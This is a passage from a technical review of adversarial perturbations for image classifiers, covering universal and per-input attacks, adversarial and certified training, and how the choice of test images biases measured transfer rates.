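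Pretraining also weakens shortcuts in unlearnable data. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) found that existing perturbations work on networks trained from scratch but lose their effect on pretrained ones. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) also treats pretrained weights as a weakness of unlearnable data, and freezes different parts of a network to see where the weakness arises. Apparently, a pretrained network relies less on shortcuts because it can already recognise the contents of a photograph. If this also holds for relabelled data, the 26.5% depends on starting with an untrained network as well as on the perturbations.

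Two other studies question whether accuracy on a single task is a good measure of what a network has learned. In *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) found that supposedly unlearnable images still worked well for training a network to divide scenes into regions. They also measured how much the training loss changes when each layer's weights move slightly. The loss changed little for most unlearnable sets, as if the network had almost nothing left to learn, but it changed more for per-image adversarial perturbations. In *SoK*, a review of 187 papers, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) add that small changes to a network's weights can recover knowledge that its accuracy didn't reveal.

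Perturbations can also be compared without training on them, so that shortcuts can't interfere. Park and colleagues added perturbations to images and measured how often another trained network, either a second ResNet-18 or a VGG16, assigned the target class. They counted only images on which the attack had fooled the source model. Universal perturbations transferred less often than per-input ones for every target class, which suggests that they contain less of what different networks share. This comparison is also imperfect, because a universal attack may only just fool the source model on many images, while a per-input attack usually succeeds by a wide margin, and narrow successes are less likely to transfer.

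Given the combined evidence, universal perturbations probably contain less useful signal, but the gap between 74.5% and 23.2% on the ImageNet subset does not measure how much less.

### Perturbations that succeed and teach nothing

A per-input attack can fool the source model completely and still leave nothing for a new model to learn. Nakkiran (2019) demonstrated this in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, a comment on the original relabelling experiment.

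Ordinary PGD tends to add features of the target class. For example, turning a dog into an airplane may make the picture slightly bluer, because airplanes often appear against the sky. Nakkiran tried to prevent this by training ten more networks, f₁ to f₁₀, with the same design as the source model f but different random starts. The attack then minimises

$$L(f, x+\delta, t) \;+\; \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x+\delta, y)$$

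The first term makes the source model predict the target t. The second makes the other ten networks keep predicting the correct class y. A perturbation can achieve both only by exploiting something particular to the source model.

Nakkiran tested these perturbations on a newly trained network, then repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 with fixed targets. The perturbation budgets were 8/255 under ℓ∞ and 2.5 under ℓ2.

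| | PGD, ℓ∞ | Nakkiran, ℓ∞ | PGD, ℓ2 | Nakkiran, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the source model | 99.6% | 98.6% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Transfer to a new network | 52.1% | 0.8% | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| Model trained on the perturbed images: correct class | 23.7% | 2.5% | 33.2% | 2.8% |
| Same model: next class in the list | 40.4% | 75.9% | 27.3% | 70.8% |

Both attacks nearly always fool the source model, so success filtering would have kept almost all of Nakkiran's images. Yet models trained on those images just learned to match each object's shape to the wrong label.

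The perturbations could still contain features despite the 2.5% result. The second term in the loss rewards features of the original class, and with fixed targets these would push a new model towards the wrong answer. Random targets remove this problem, because the original class no longer predicts the label. With random targets, Crawford and colleagues got 11.3%, barely above chance, compared with 62.0% for ordinary perturbations. This is better evidence that Nakkiran's perturbations contain almost no information about the target.

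Ilyas and colleagues reply that they claimed only that some adversarial perturbations use useful features, not that all do. They also see the result as support for a link between transfer and learning, since models don't learn useful features from perturbations that fail to transfer between models.

Nakkiran's other example shows where such perturbations might come from. The task is to tell all-black images from all-white ones when the pixels are slightly noisy and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule solves it even if an attacker can shift every pixel by 0.9 on the scale used. But a ResNet-18 trained until it fits nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, changes its answer on almost every test image after a shift of 0.01. The same network is still robust after one pass through the data. Fitting the wrong labels is enough to explain the vulnerability in this example,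 without any fragile pattern in the images.

### A measure for individual images

Crawford and colleagues set out to measure which ordinary adversarial images resemble Nakkiran's. They train four more copies of the source model with different random starts and average their output probabilities, written f̃. For an image x with label y and a perturbed version x + δ that the source model classifies as t, the measure is

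$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x),\, \tilde f(x+\delta)\big)}{\text{average } JS\big(\tilde f(x_1),\, \tilde f(x_2)\big)}$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance between two sets of probabilities, which is zero when they are identical. The denominator is the average distance between the networks' outputs for two ordinary images, one from class y and one from class t. Suppose this average is 0.8 for cats and birds. If a perturbation moves the four networks' output for a cat by 0.04, JS_Δ is 0.04/0.8 = 0.05, so the output barely changes. A value of 1 means that the perturbation changes the output as much as replacing the cat with a bird would on average.

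Crawford and colleagues call successful perturbations with very low JS_Δ "adversarial bugs", though they expect a continuous range rather than two distinct groups. They ran targeted, 100-step PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, and kept only the successful ones. The table shows the percentage of these with JS_Δ below 0.10. A dash means they report no figure.

| ℓ∞ budget | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, robustly trained | SVHN, ordinary | SVHN, robustly trained |
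|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – | – | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – | 34.7% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% | 21.5% | 14.2% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% | 10.3% | 9.4% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% | 1.2% | 7.0% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% | – | 1.3% |

At small budgets, many successful attacks have little effect on models other than the source model. At 3/255, the ordinary CIFAR-10 model classifies only 3.7% of images correctly, so almost every attack succeeds, but about 40% of the successful attacks barely change the other networks' outputs. If a dataset builder used this budget and filtered only by success, the dataset would keep all those images with target labels that only the source model predicts, whereas at 8/255 it would contain almost no such images.

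The smallest perturbation that moves features shared by several networks also varies between images. Crawford and colleagues estimated it by attacking the source model with gradients from the four other networks. On CIFAR-10, its ℓ2 norm averaged 0.38 ± 0.21 for an ordinary model. The original relabelling experiment used a budget of 0.5, only slightly above that average, so the budget may have been too small to add useful features to a sizeable minority of images, even though nearly every attack succeeded. For a robustly trained model the average was 1.61, which helps explain why new models learned so little about the targets when Ilyas and colleagues used a robust source model with the same budget.

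One way to reduce the problem is to train the source model with sharpness-aware minimisation, which searches for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. With a source model trained this way, the share of successes below 0.10 at 3/255 fell from 39.6% to 16.2%. The norm needed to move shared features stayed the same, so the method seems to remove quirks of the individual model without making useful features harder to change.

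Crawford and colleagues also found a sign of a bug that can be checked without extra networks. They randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured perturbed images, as in training, and ran the source model again. Images with ordinary perturbations kept their target label 95.1% of the time. Images with Nakkiran's perturbations kept it 3.9% of the time and returned to their original class 85.7% of the time. Checking whether the target label survives such changes would therefore catch many bugs. The check would be less useful for universal perturbations, because they tolerate shifts fairly well even though new models learn little from them.

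A high JS_Δ doesn't guarantee that the target label is justified either. The measure records any change in the other networks' outputs, whether towards the target, a third class or uncertainty. At a budget of 8/255, only 0.2% of successful attacks on the ordinary CIFAR-10 model scored below 0.10, yet Nakkiran found that ordinary perturbations at that budget made a new network predict the target class just 52.1% of the time. The attacks and networks differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a perturbation can clearly disturb other networks without making them predict the target class.

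A stricter filter would keep an image only if several independently trained networks also assign it the target class. Going by Nakkiran's transfer rates, requiring agreement from just one other network would remove about half of the images at the ℓ∞ budget and a sixth at the ℓ2 budget. The stricter filter would also favour photographs that already resemble their target classes, so the builder would need the unperturbed control even more than with ordinary success filtering.

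## Training on perturbed inputs with their correct labels

Nobody has to decide how to label a failed attack when the purpose of the perturbed images is to make a classifier more robust. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, perturbs each training image to raise the loss and then trains the network to give the image its original label:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L(x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

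Here θ stands for the network's weights. These change throughout training, so PGD computes new perturbations for every batch. A faintly perturbed image of a cat still shows a cat, so the label "cat" is correct whether the network currently predicts "cat" or "bird".

### What a network learns from a failed attack

The network learns less from a perturbed input when the attack fails to fool it. With cross-entropy, the training signal on the correct class's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network gives to that class. An attack that lowers p to 0.1 produces a signal of 0.9, while one that leaves p at 0.95 produces a signal of 0.05, an eighteenth as much. An attack that narrowly fails, lowering p to 0.5, still produces a substantial signal of 0.5.

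Failed attacks can still dominate training when there are many of them. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) calls images that resist attack "guarded" and tracks how many there are as a ResNet-18 trains on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255. The number keeps growing, and jumps when the learning rate drops after 30 passes through the data. The paper argues that these images then outweigh the few on which the attack still succeeds. The network keeps improving on perturbed training images while getting worse on perturbed test images.

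### One budget for every image

A fixed perturbation budget is too small for an image far from the decision boundary, because the attack fails and the network learns little. The same budget can be too large for other images. In *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019) show a bird from CIFAR-10 that a perturbation of 8/255 can make look like a deer. A network that learns to answer "bird" for every image within this budget has to misclassify some deer.

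If a perturbation changes an image's true class, the label the image inherits is wrong and acts as label noise. Unlike random mistakes in a dataset, these errors fall mainly on images that were already ambiguous. A label can also be too confident without being wrong. Cheng, Lei and colleagues (2020) point out in *CAT* that if a perturbation moves an image exactly onto the boundary between two classes, an ideal classifier should give each class a probability of 0.5, but the training label still assigns 1 and 0.

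They illustrate the damage with two classes of points that a straight line separates with a margin of 1.75. Adversarial training with a budget of 1 finds nearly the right line, but with a budget of 4 it finds a much worse one. They also trained a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ budgets of about 2.6, 5.1 and 7.7 levels out of 255, then attacked all three networks with the smallest budget. Accuracy on the training images was above 99% for all three, but accuracy on test images fell from 69.8% with the smallest training budget to 66.0% with the largest. Fitting noisy labels would produce this pattern, but any harder training task might produce it too.

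### Fine-tuning on ten universal perturbations

The first attempt to train against universal perturbations used a fixed collection of them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed ten for the ImageNet classifier VGG-F, then trained the network for five more passes through the data. Each training image had a 50% chance of receiving one of the ten, chosen at random, and kept its correct label. They computed a new universal perturbation against the fine-tuned network, with the same ℓ∞ budget of 10/255. Its fooling rate was 76.2%, compared with 93.7% before fine-tuning.

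A second round with ten new perturbations gave 80.0%, and further rounds never improved on 76.2%. The network also made slightly more mistakes on clean images.

In a footnote, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues explain that they scaled the perturbation separately for each image, multiplying it by the smallest factor that made the network change its prediction. Every image received the same pattern, but some received it much more faintly than others. The researchers observed that this led to less overfitting than adding the perturbation at full size to every image.

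They don't explain why, but there are two plausible reasons. Ten patterns that always appear at the same strength are easy to memorise, much like the shared patterns in unlearnable data. Scaling also turns failed attacks into successful ones and places each image just across the decision boundary, where the correct label still provides a strong training signal. Scaling can't help when no multiple of the perturbation fools the network. The footnote omits what happened to such images and whether the scaled perturbations stayed within the budget.

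### Updating one perturbation throughout training

Mummadi and colleagues suspect that defences of this kind work poorly because the network overfits to perturbations that stay the same while its weights change. Computing a full universal perturbation for every batch would solve this, but it would be far too slow. Shafahi and colleagues instead keep a single perturbation δ and improve it a little with each batch:

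1. Add the current δ to every image in the batch.
2. Adjust the network's weights to lower the loss for the correct labels.
3. Compute the gradient of the batch's average loss with respect to δ, and move every colour value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project δ back into the budget and use it for the next batch.

If δ starts at zero, each of its colour values is always −ε, 0 or +ε. A value at +ε stays there if the next batch pushes it in the same direction and returns to zero if it doesn't, so it takes two batches to change sign. The perturbation can therefore adapt as the network changes, but it has to work on images from many batches.

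The method takes about twice as long as ordinary training. A faster version computes the gradients for the weights and for δ in the same pass, which removes nearly all the extra time. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Perturbations used in training | Clean images | Under a universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| Per-input, one gradient step | 91.4% | 51.0% |
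| Per-input, PGD | 87.3% | 86.1% |
| Universal | 93.5% | 91.8% |
| Universal, low-cost version | 93.5% | 86.1% |

Ordinary adversarial training with PGD protects a network well against universal perturbations, which lower its accuracy by only about one point. However, the network's accuracy on clean images is 8 points lower than that of an undefended network. Universal training avoids most of this loss because the network only has to resist perturbations shared across images, rather than ones tailored to each image.

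Training on universal perturbations also protects much less against per-input attacks. A 20-step PGD attack at the same budget reduced the universally trained network's accuracy to 17.2%. When Shafahi and colleagues updated δ with a different optimiser, Adam, accuracy under a universal perturbation was almost the same, at 91.6%, but accuracy under the per-input attack was only 2.6%. Training can evidently remove the directions that fool the network on many images while leaving most images with a direction of their own that still fools it.

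On ImageNet, with a budget of 10/255, universal training raised the accuracy of the older network AlexNet under attack from 3.9% to 42.0%, and lowered its clean accuracy from 56.4% to 49.5%. The faster version reached only 28.3% under attack, so it sacrifices more accuracy here than on CIFAR-10. The accuracy of a larger network, ResNet-101, under attack rose from 7.2% to 74.4%.

### Sharing a perturbation within a batch

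Mummadi and colleagues doubt that a perturbation updated in small steps always stays effective as the network changes. Their method, shared adversarial training, divides each batch into groups of images and computes a new perturbation for each group. It uses a few steps of PGD to raise the group's average loss, then trains the network on a weighted mixture of the losses on clean and perturbed images. This takes no longer than ordinary adversarial training, because both methods compute a gradient for every image and shared adversarial training only has to average them within each group.

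They again measure robustness by the smallest universal ℓ∞ perturbation that causes a 75% error rate. This was 14.9/255 for the undefended CIFAR-10 network, which had a clean accuracy of 93.25%. The next table compares three defended networks with clean accuracies close to 90%.

| Images per perturbation | Training budget | Clean accuracy | Smallest universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4/255 | 89.7% | 38.1/255 |
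| 8 | 6/255 | 89.9% | 37.1/255 |
| 64 | 14/255 | 89.9% | 44.1/255 |

A perturbation that 64 images share does less harm to each of them, so the network can train with more than three times the budget at the same clean accuracy. Mummadi and colleagues trained 36 networks for each group size. The measured sizes were noisy, and some networks trained with larger budgets were less robust than others trained with smaller ones, but groups of 64 were still about 5 levels ahead of ordinary adversarial training at equal clean accuracy. Groups of 64 also raised the smallest universal perturbation to 22.7/255 with no loss of clean accuracy.

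Making a network more robust to universal perturbations can make it less robust to per-input ones. Mummadi and colleagues compared two defended versions of the network that labels street scenes, both with similar accuracy on clean images. The table gives the size of perturbation that makes each version output the attacker's chosen scene.

| Training | Made for one image | Universal |
|---|---|---|
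| Undefended | about 3/255 | 20/255 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 11/255 | 63/255 |
| Shared adversarial training | 6/255 | 112/255 |

One proposed explanation is that a per-input perturbation can both add patterns from the target scene and erase edges in the original one. A universal perturbation can only add patterns, because the attacker doesn't know where each input's edges will be. Training on universal perturbations therefore mostly teaches the network to ignore added patterns.

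Mummadi and colleagues also repeated the 2017 fine-tuning defence on CIFAR-10. It gave a worse combination of accuracy and robustness than even ordinary adversarial training, and took 3,118 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 189. However, their description doesn't mention scaling the perturbation for each image, so they may have tested the version that overfits more.

### Proving robustness to universal perturbations

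All these accuracies depend on the attacks the researchers tried, and a stronger attack could lower them. Certified training instead produces networks for which a verification program can prove that no perturbation within the budget succeeds.

A per-input guarantee also covers universal perturbations. If a program proves that no permitted perturbation fools the network on 60 of 100 images, then no permitted universal perturbation can fool it on more than the other 40. But the per-input guarantee is stricter than a defense against universal perturbations needs to be. A perturbation that fools the network on only one image out of 10,000 breaks the guarantee for that image but is nearly useless as a universal perturbation. Training the network to resist all such perturbations lowers its accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

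Xu and Singh therefore consider only perturbations that fool the network on at least k images. This set shrinks as k grows, so the highest loss that any perturbation in it can cause falls or stays the same. That loss is still an upper bound on the loss from the worst universal perturbation, as long as that perturbation fools the network on at least k images. Setting k = 1 gives the per-input problem, and their method, CITRUS, uses k = 2.

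Finding every perturbation that works on two images would be too slow, so CITRUS relies on a simpler fact. If a perturbation fools the network on image A and on at least one other image, it belongs to the set of perturbations that work on the other images. Training on A can therefore use perturbations computed for the rest of the batch and leave out A's own:

1. Compute a per-input perturbation for each image in a batch of five.
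2. Add each image's perturbation to the other four images, which gives 20 combinations.
3. Draw a small box around each combination, within which every colour value may vary slightly.
4. Calculate the lowest and highest value that each unit in the network can take for inputs in the box, layer by layer.
5. Train the network so that the lowest possible score for the correct class exceeds the highest possible score for every other class.

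The small boxes don't cover every dangerous perturbation, so this training can't prove the network robust by itself. To get a proof, Xu and Singh run a separate program after training, on groups of five test images. For each group, it calculates how many images the network must still classify correctly whichever single perturbation the attacker adds to all five. The average over the groups is a conservative estimate for the whole test set, because the attacker can use a different perturbation for each group.

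The table compares CITRUS with the best result from three per-input certified methods. The best clean and certified accuracies sometimes come from different methods.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Clean, per-input | Clean, CITRUS | Certified, per-input | Certified, CITRUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits), 0.1 | 99.2% | 99.3% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.8% | 99.0% | 95.4% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.8% | 83.5% | 66.6% | 67.0% |
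| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 52.8% | 63.1% | 41.6% | 39.9% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 29.0% | 35.6% | 24.7% | 26.3% |

The improvement is mostly in clean accuracy, which rises by up to 10.3 points. Certified accuracy is higher in three of the five rows, but usually by less than a point. This fits the method's purpose, which is to avoid giving up clean accuracy for protection that isn't needed against universal perturbations.

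Networks trained so that their robustness can be proved are still much less accurate than networks whose robustness has only been tested. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the CITRUS network classifies 63.1% of clean images correctly, while Shafahi and colleagues' network classifies 91.8% correctly even under the universal attacks they tried. Yet Xu and Singh could certify an accuracy of only 0.87% for a network trained with Shafahi and colleagues' method. The true accuracy under the worst universal perturbation lies somewhere between 0.87% and 91.8%. It could be well above 0.87%, because the verification program makes approximations that are probably very loose for networks not trained with it in mind.

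### A separate budget for each image

Balaji and colleagues replace the unsuitable fixed budget with a separate one, εᵢ, for each training image. They first attack the image with a slightly larger budget than the last one. If the attack fails, the larger budget becomes the new target. If it succeeds, they try the old budget. The target stays at the old budget if this second attack fails, and drops below it by the same amount if it succeeds. The budget then moves part of the way to the target, so that one unusual result doesn't change it too much. Over time, εᵢ becomes an estimate of the smallest perturbation that fools the network on that image.

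On CIFAR-10, training usually begins with about ten passes at a fixed perturbation budget, because an untrained network makes random predictions and all the budgets would otherwise shrink at once. Images that the network misclassifies without an attack go into training unperturbed.

On CIFAR-10, this raised a large network's clean accuracy from 86.9% to 91.3%, and its accuracy under a 1,000-step attack at 8/255 from 44.8% to 46.5%. For a smaller network, clean accuracy rose by 4 points but accuracy under attack fell by 1 point. Images that ended up with small budgets often looked ambiguous to people as well.

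On CIFAR-10, Balaji and colleagues compared their adaptive method with fixed budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 and found that it gave a better trade-off. Their ImageNet results are harder to interpret because they tested only one fixed budget there, 16/255. Compared with a ResNet-50 trained at that budget, the adaptive version gained about 11 points on clean images and under targeted attacks at 4/255, but lost 13 points at 16/255. Training at a smaller fixed budget would presumably shift accuracy in the same way.

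### Softer labels for larger perturbations

Cheng and colleagues adjust the label as well as the budget. Each image's budget starts at zero and grows by about 1.3 levels out of 255 whenever an attack with the larger budget fails, up to a maximum of 8/255. The label then becomes

$$\tilde y_i = (1 - c\,\varepsilon_i)\,y_i + c\,\varepsilon_i\,u$$

where yᵢ gives all the probability to the correct class, u spreads it randomly over all the classes, and c is 10. For a CIFAR-10 image with a budget of 2/255, the correct class gets a probability of about 0.93 on average. At the maximum budget it gets about 0.72.

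This rule doesn't quite match the argument for it. An image gets a small budget because a slightly larger perturbation fools the network, so the perturbed image is close to the boundary and should have an uncertain label. But the softest label goes to an image that reaches the maximum budget, even though that image may still be far from the boundary.

A network trained this way reportedly classified 93.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255, its accuracy was 73.4%, compared with 52.7% for ordinary adversarial training. The most robust model in Bunzel's 2026 list scored only two points higher, but against a much more demanding set of attacks. When Cheng and colleagues replaced the attack's cross-entropy loss with one based on the difference between class scores, their network's accuracy fell to 61.9%. Soft labels may therefore have made the network harder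 to attack through cross-entropy without making it equally robust to other attacks.

Adding a similar score-difference term to the training loss raised the second figure to 71.7%, but the model was then trained against the kind of attack used to test it. Cheng and colleagues also found that neither individual budgets nor soft labels alone significantly improved robustness. *A Hybrid Training-time and Run-time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Modulation Classification* (2024) has since applied the method to radio signals.

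### More weight for images near the boundary

With individual budgets, the network has to withstand smaller perturbations of images near the decision boundary, whereas other methods concentrate on those images. *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs* (2023) describes one such method, max-margin training, as an attempt to push the boundary away from correctly classified images within a set distance of it.

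Geometry-aware training keeps the budget fixed and changes how much each image counts. It runs PGD for K steps and counts the number of steps, κ, at which the network still predicts the correct class. The image's weight is

$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + \tanh\!\big(\lambda + 5\,(1 - 2\kappa/K)\big)\right]$$

where λ is a setting that the researcher chooses. With λ = 0 and K = 10, an image that holds out for 3 steps gets a weight of 0.98, one that holds out for 7 steps gets 0.02, and one that survives all 10 gets less than 0.0001. The method then rescales the weights so that they average 1 within each batch. In effect it drops the images on which the attack fails, as Park and colleagues did, but because they teach the network little and not because their labels are wrong.

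On CIFAR-10, geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training appeared to raise accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 46.7% to 53.8%, with about a point less clean accuracy. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) changed the attack only by multiplying the network's class scores by 10 before computing the loss. This leaves every prediction the same but changes the gradient that the attack follows. Accuracy fell to 43.9%, below the 46.7% for ordinary adversarial training. The same change did not make the network with ordinary adversarial training any easier to attack.

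Running the original attack for 200 steps barely lowered the accuracy, so more computation alone would not have revealed the problem. The geometry-aware paper acknowledges that its networks resist PGD better than other attacks. Its method also uses PGD to decide which images are safe to ignore, so an image that the network still classifies correctly after all ten steps may have almost no influence on training, even if a slightly different attack would fool the network.

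## Test sets made from perturbed inputs

Researchers who test attacks or defences on ImageNet rarely have the resources to perturb all 50,000 validation images. Most perturb a subset, commonly 1,000 images that the models classify correctly, and assume that another 1,000 would give similar results. In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption for transfer attacks, in which a perturbation computed against one model has to fool another.

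### Images that seven models classify correctly

Ozbulak and colleagues used five convolutional networks (AlexNet, SqueezeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121) and two vision transformers (ViT-B and the larger ViT-L). They kept only the images that all seven models classified correctly, which left 19,025 images, or 38% of the validation set.

This rule already affects the results. AlexNet classifies little more than half of ImageNet correctly, so the images it gets right are probably easy ones with large margins. Transfer rates would probably be higher if each pair of models were tested on all the images that both classify correctly.

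They attacked every image on every model with PGD, MI-FGSM and the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW). MI-FGSM is a variant of PGD that carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps. CW searches for a small ℓ2 perturbation that gives the target class the highest score by a clear margin. PGD and MI-FGSM had an ℓ∞ budget of 38/255, nearly five times the usual 8/255. Each attack targeted a random wrong class and, if it failed, tried another, up to five classes in total. A transfer counted as successful if the second model gave any wrong label.

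Seven models form 42 ordered pairs of source and tested model, so each attack had 19,025 × 42 = 799,050 chances to transfer. CW examples transferred 115,688 times (14%), PGD examples 173,542 times (22%) and MI-FGSM examples 535,775 times (67%). MI-FGSM produced about two thirds of the 825,005 transferring examples.

Averaged over the three attacks, 585 images transferred in fewer than 5 of the 42 pairs, while 1,743 transferred in more than 25.

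Ozbulak and colleagues also applied random noise and uniform changes in brightness, again limited to 38 levels out of 255. These changes alone, without an attack, changed the label of 9,615 images (51%) on at least one model. That criterion is easy to meet, because there were seven models and each image got up to 5 rounds of uniform noise, up to 11 samples of Gaussian noise and every brightness shift within the limit. Even so, adversarial perturbations computed from these 9,615 images transferred much more often than those from the other 9,410.

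A model's class probabilities partly predict which images transfer. Ozbulak and colleagues divided the second-highest probability by the highest, so a ratio near 1 means the two are nearly equal. Across images, the ratio's correlation with the number of successful transfers was 0.58 for PGD, 0.57 for CW and 0.42 for MI-FGSM.

### Sampling error and selection

To see how much the choice of images matters, Ozbulak and colleagues drew 1,000 images at random from the 19,025, recorded the transfer rate, and repeated this 10,000 times. They report that the lowest and highest rates differed by up to 12.5 points, and conclude that even random sampling can produce conflicting results.

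The 12.5 points match PGD perturbations computed on ViT-B and tested on ViT-L. These transferred on 44.7% of images on average, and the samples ranged from 38.7% to 51.2%. The standard error of a random sample of this size is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.447 \times 0.553}{1000}\left(1-\frac{1000}{19025}\right)} \;\approx\; 0.015$$

or about 1.5 points. The lowest and highest of 10,000 draws from a bell curve are typically 7.7 standard errors apart, which here is just under 12 points. Plain sampling error therefore explains nearly all of the range.

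Differences in fragility between images don't increase the standard error. For a given pair of models, each image either transfers or doesn't, and the standard error depends only on the overall share that do. If every image had the same 44.7% chance of transferring, the share would vary at least as much between samples.

The range also grows with the number of draws, and researchers would not normally repeat an experiment 10,000 times and report the extremes. Two research groups that each drew one sample of 1,000 would differ by 1.7 points on average, and by more than about 4.2 points only one time in twenty. Such differences are enough to reverse the ranking of two similar attacks, but they are much smaller than the 12.5-point range.

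Some of the reported ranges don't fit this formula. CW perturbations computed on ViT-L and tested on AlexNet transferred on 12.5% of images on average. This should give a range of about 8 points, but the reported range is 6.1% to 18.2%. Ozbulak and colleagues also report that leaving out the quarter of images with the highest ratios and the quarter with the lowest narrows the 12.5-point range to 7.6 points. By the same calculation, the range should still have been about 11 points, because the average transfer rate hardly changed. Neither result follows from the sampling procedure the paper describes.

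Choosing images by confidence has a much larger, systematic effect. The next table compares the 10% of images with the lowest probability ratios, where the top class is furthest ahead, to the 10% with the highest.

| Attack, source model → tested model | Lowest ratios | All images | Highest ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| CW, ViT-L → ViT-B | 12.3% | 26.7% | 56.9% |
| PGD, ViT-L → ViT-B | 52.6% | 67.2% | 86.0% |
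| PGD, DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 7.4% | 29.4% | 69.2% |
| PGD, ViT-L → AlexNet | 1.7% | 34.2% | 88.2% |

On the full set, PGD transfers from ViT-L to ViT-B two and a half times as often as CW does. But a study that tested CW only on the least certain tenth of inputs would report a transfer rate of 56.9%, while one that tested PGD only on the most certain tenth would report 52.6%. A reader comparing the two studies would wrongly conclude that CW transfers more often.

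Quadrupling the number of images halves the sampling error but doesn't reduce the bias from a selection rule. Few researchers would deliberately choose images by confidence, but other rules can do so indirectly. Requiring several models to classify an image correctly favours high-confidence images, as does keeping only images that people find unambiguous.

Testing attacks on the same images makes them easier to compare. Many papers use 1,000 ImageNet pictures from a competition at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) uses this set, and it is also the main test set in *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026), where the targets are four convolutional networks and four transformers. If the set were unusually fragile, all the attacks would score higher. Their ranking could still depend on the set, because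 the attack that does best on fragile images may not do best on others. Researchers may also have tuned their methods to these pictures over nine years of reuse.

### Transfer tests that keep only successes

Both papers measure success over all the perturbed images. In their transfer test, Park and colleagues count only the images that fooled the source model, and they leave out images that already belong to the target class.

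The condition makes sense because Park and colleagues wanted to know whether the features that fool one model also fool another. If a universal perturbation fails on the source model, its failure on a second model has little bearing on that question. Without the condition, universal perturbations would appear to transfer less well simply because they fool the source model less often.

But the condition also keeps every image in the test for the per-input attacks and only some for the universal ones. The images kept for the universal attacks presumably have small margins, so other models may be more likely to misclassify them too.

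Suppose a test starts with 500 easy images and 500 hard ones, and the universal perturbation fools the source model on 400 of the easy images and 100 of the hard ones.

| | Easy images | Hard images | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-input, all 1,000 images | 400 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 60% |
| Universal, its 500 successes | 240 of 400 | 20 of 100 | 52% |
| Per-input, the same 500 images | 320 of 400 | 40 of 100 | 72% |

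The conditional test shows a gap of 8 points between the first two rows, but the transfer rate of per-input perturbations is 20 points higher for both easy and hard images. The gap between the rows is smaller because four fifths of the images in the universal test are easy, compared with half in the per-input test.

Paired sampling corrects this by counting only the images on which both attacks fooled the source model, as in the last two rows. It requires a record of which images each attack succeeded on, but no new attacks. It also reduces the sampling error in the gap between the two rates, because an unusually easy or hard image affects both. In the example, suppose 250 of the 500 images transfer under both perturbations, 110 only under the per-input one and 10 only under the universal one. The standard error of the 20-point gap is then 2.0 points, compared with 3.0 if the two rates came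 from separate samples.

In Park and colleagues' experiment, this selection probably favoured universal perturbations, which still transferred less often for every target class. Pairing is therefore unlikely to change their ranking, and the true gap may be larger than the one they measured. To correct for how narrowly each attack succeeded, one would also have to match images by the source model's margin after the attack.

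A paired test also doesn't measure what happens on the images it leaves out. If a universal perturbation fools the source model on 10% of images and transfers on all of those images, its conditional transfer rate is 100%, but an attacker using it on another model might fool that model on little more than 10% of inputs. The unconditional rate measures the practical threat, so a transfer study should report both rates.

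### Stored benchmarks

If researchers publish a set of perturbed images, others can test new models on it without recomputing the attacks. These test sets differ in which images they keep and what labels the images have.

*ImageNet-Patch*, by Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022), keeps every patched image. It uses ten adversarial patches, squares of 50 × 50 pixels that each target one class, such as "banana" or "electric guitar". A patch has no norm budget, so it can change the pixels it covers completely, but it covers only 5% of a 224 × 224-pixel image. Pintor and colleagues computed each patch against AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet together, using 20 images. They then pasted each patch, with random rotations and shifts, onto the same 5,000 images that *RobustBench* uses for ImageNet, which gave 50,000 test images.

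Each image has an original label, used to measure the model's accuracy with the patch present, and a target label, used to measure the attack's success rate. The table shows six of the models tested.

| Model | Accuracy without patch | Accuracy with patch | Classified as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet (used to make the patches) | 58.0% | 9.4% | 61.0% |
| AlexNet (used to make the patches) | 56.2% | 11.3% | 25.6% |
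| GoogLeNet | 69.7% | 46.9% | 9.0% |
| MobileNet | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 62.5% | 49.5% | 0.5% |
| Model trained on much more data | 83.8% | 77.4% | 0.8% |

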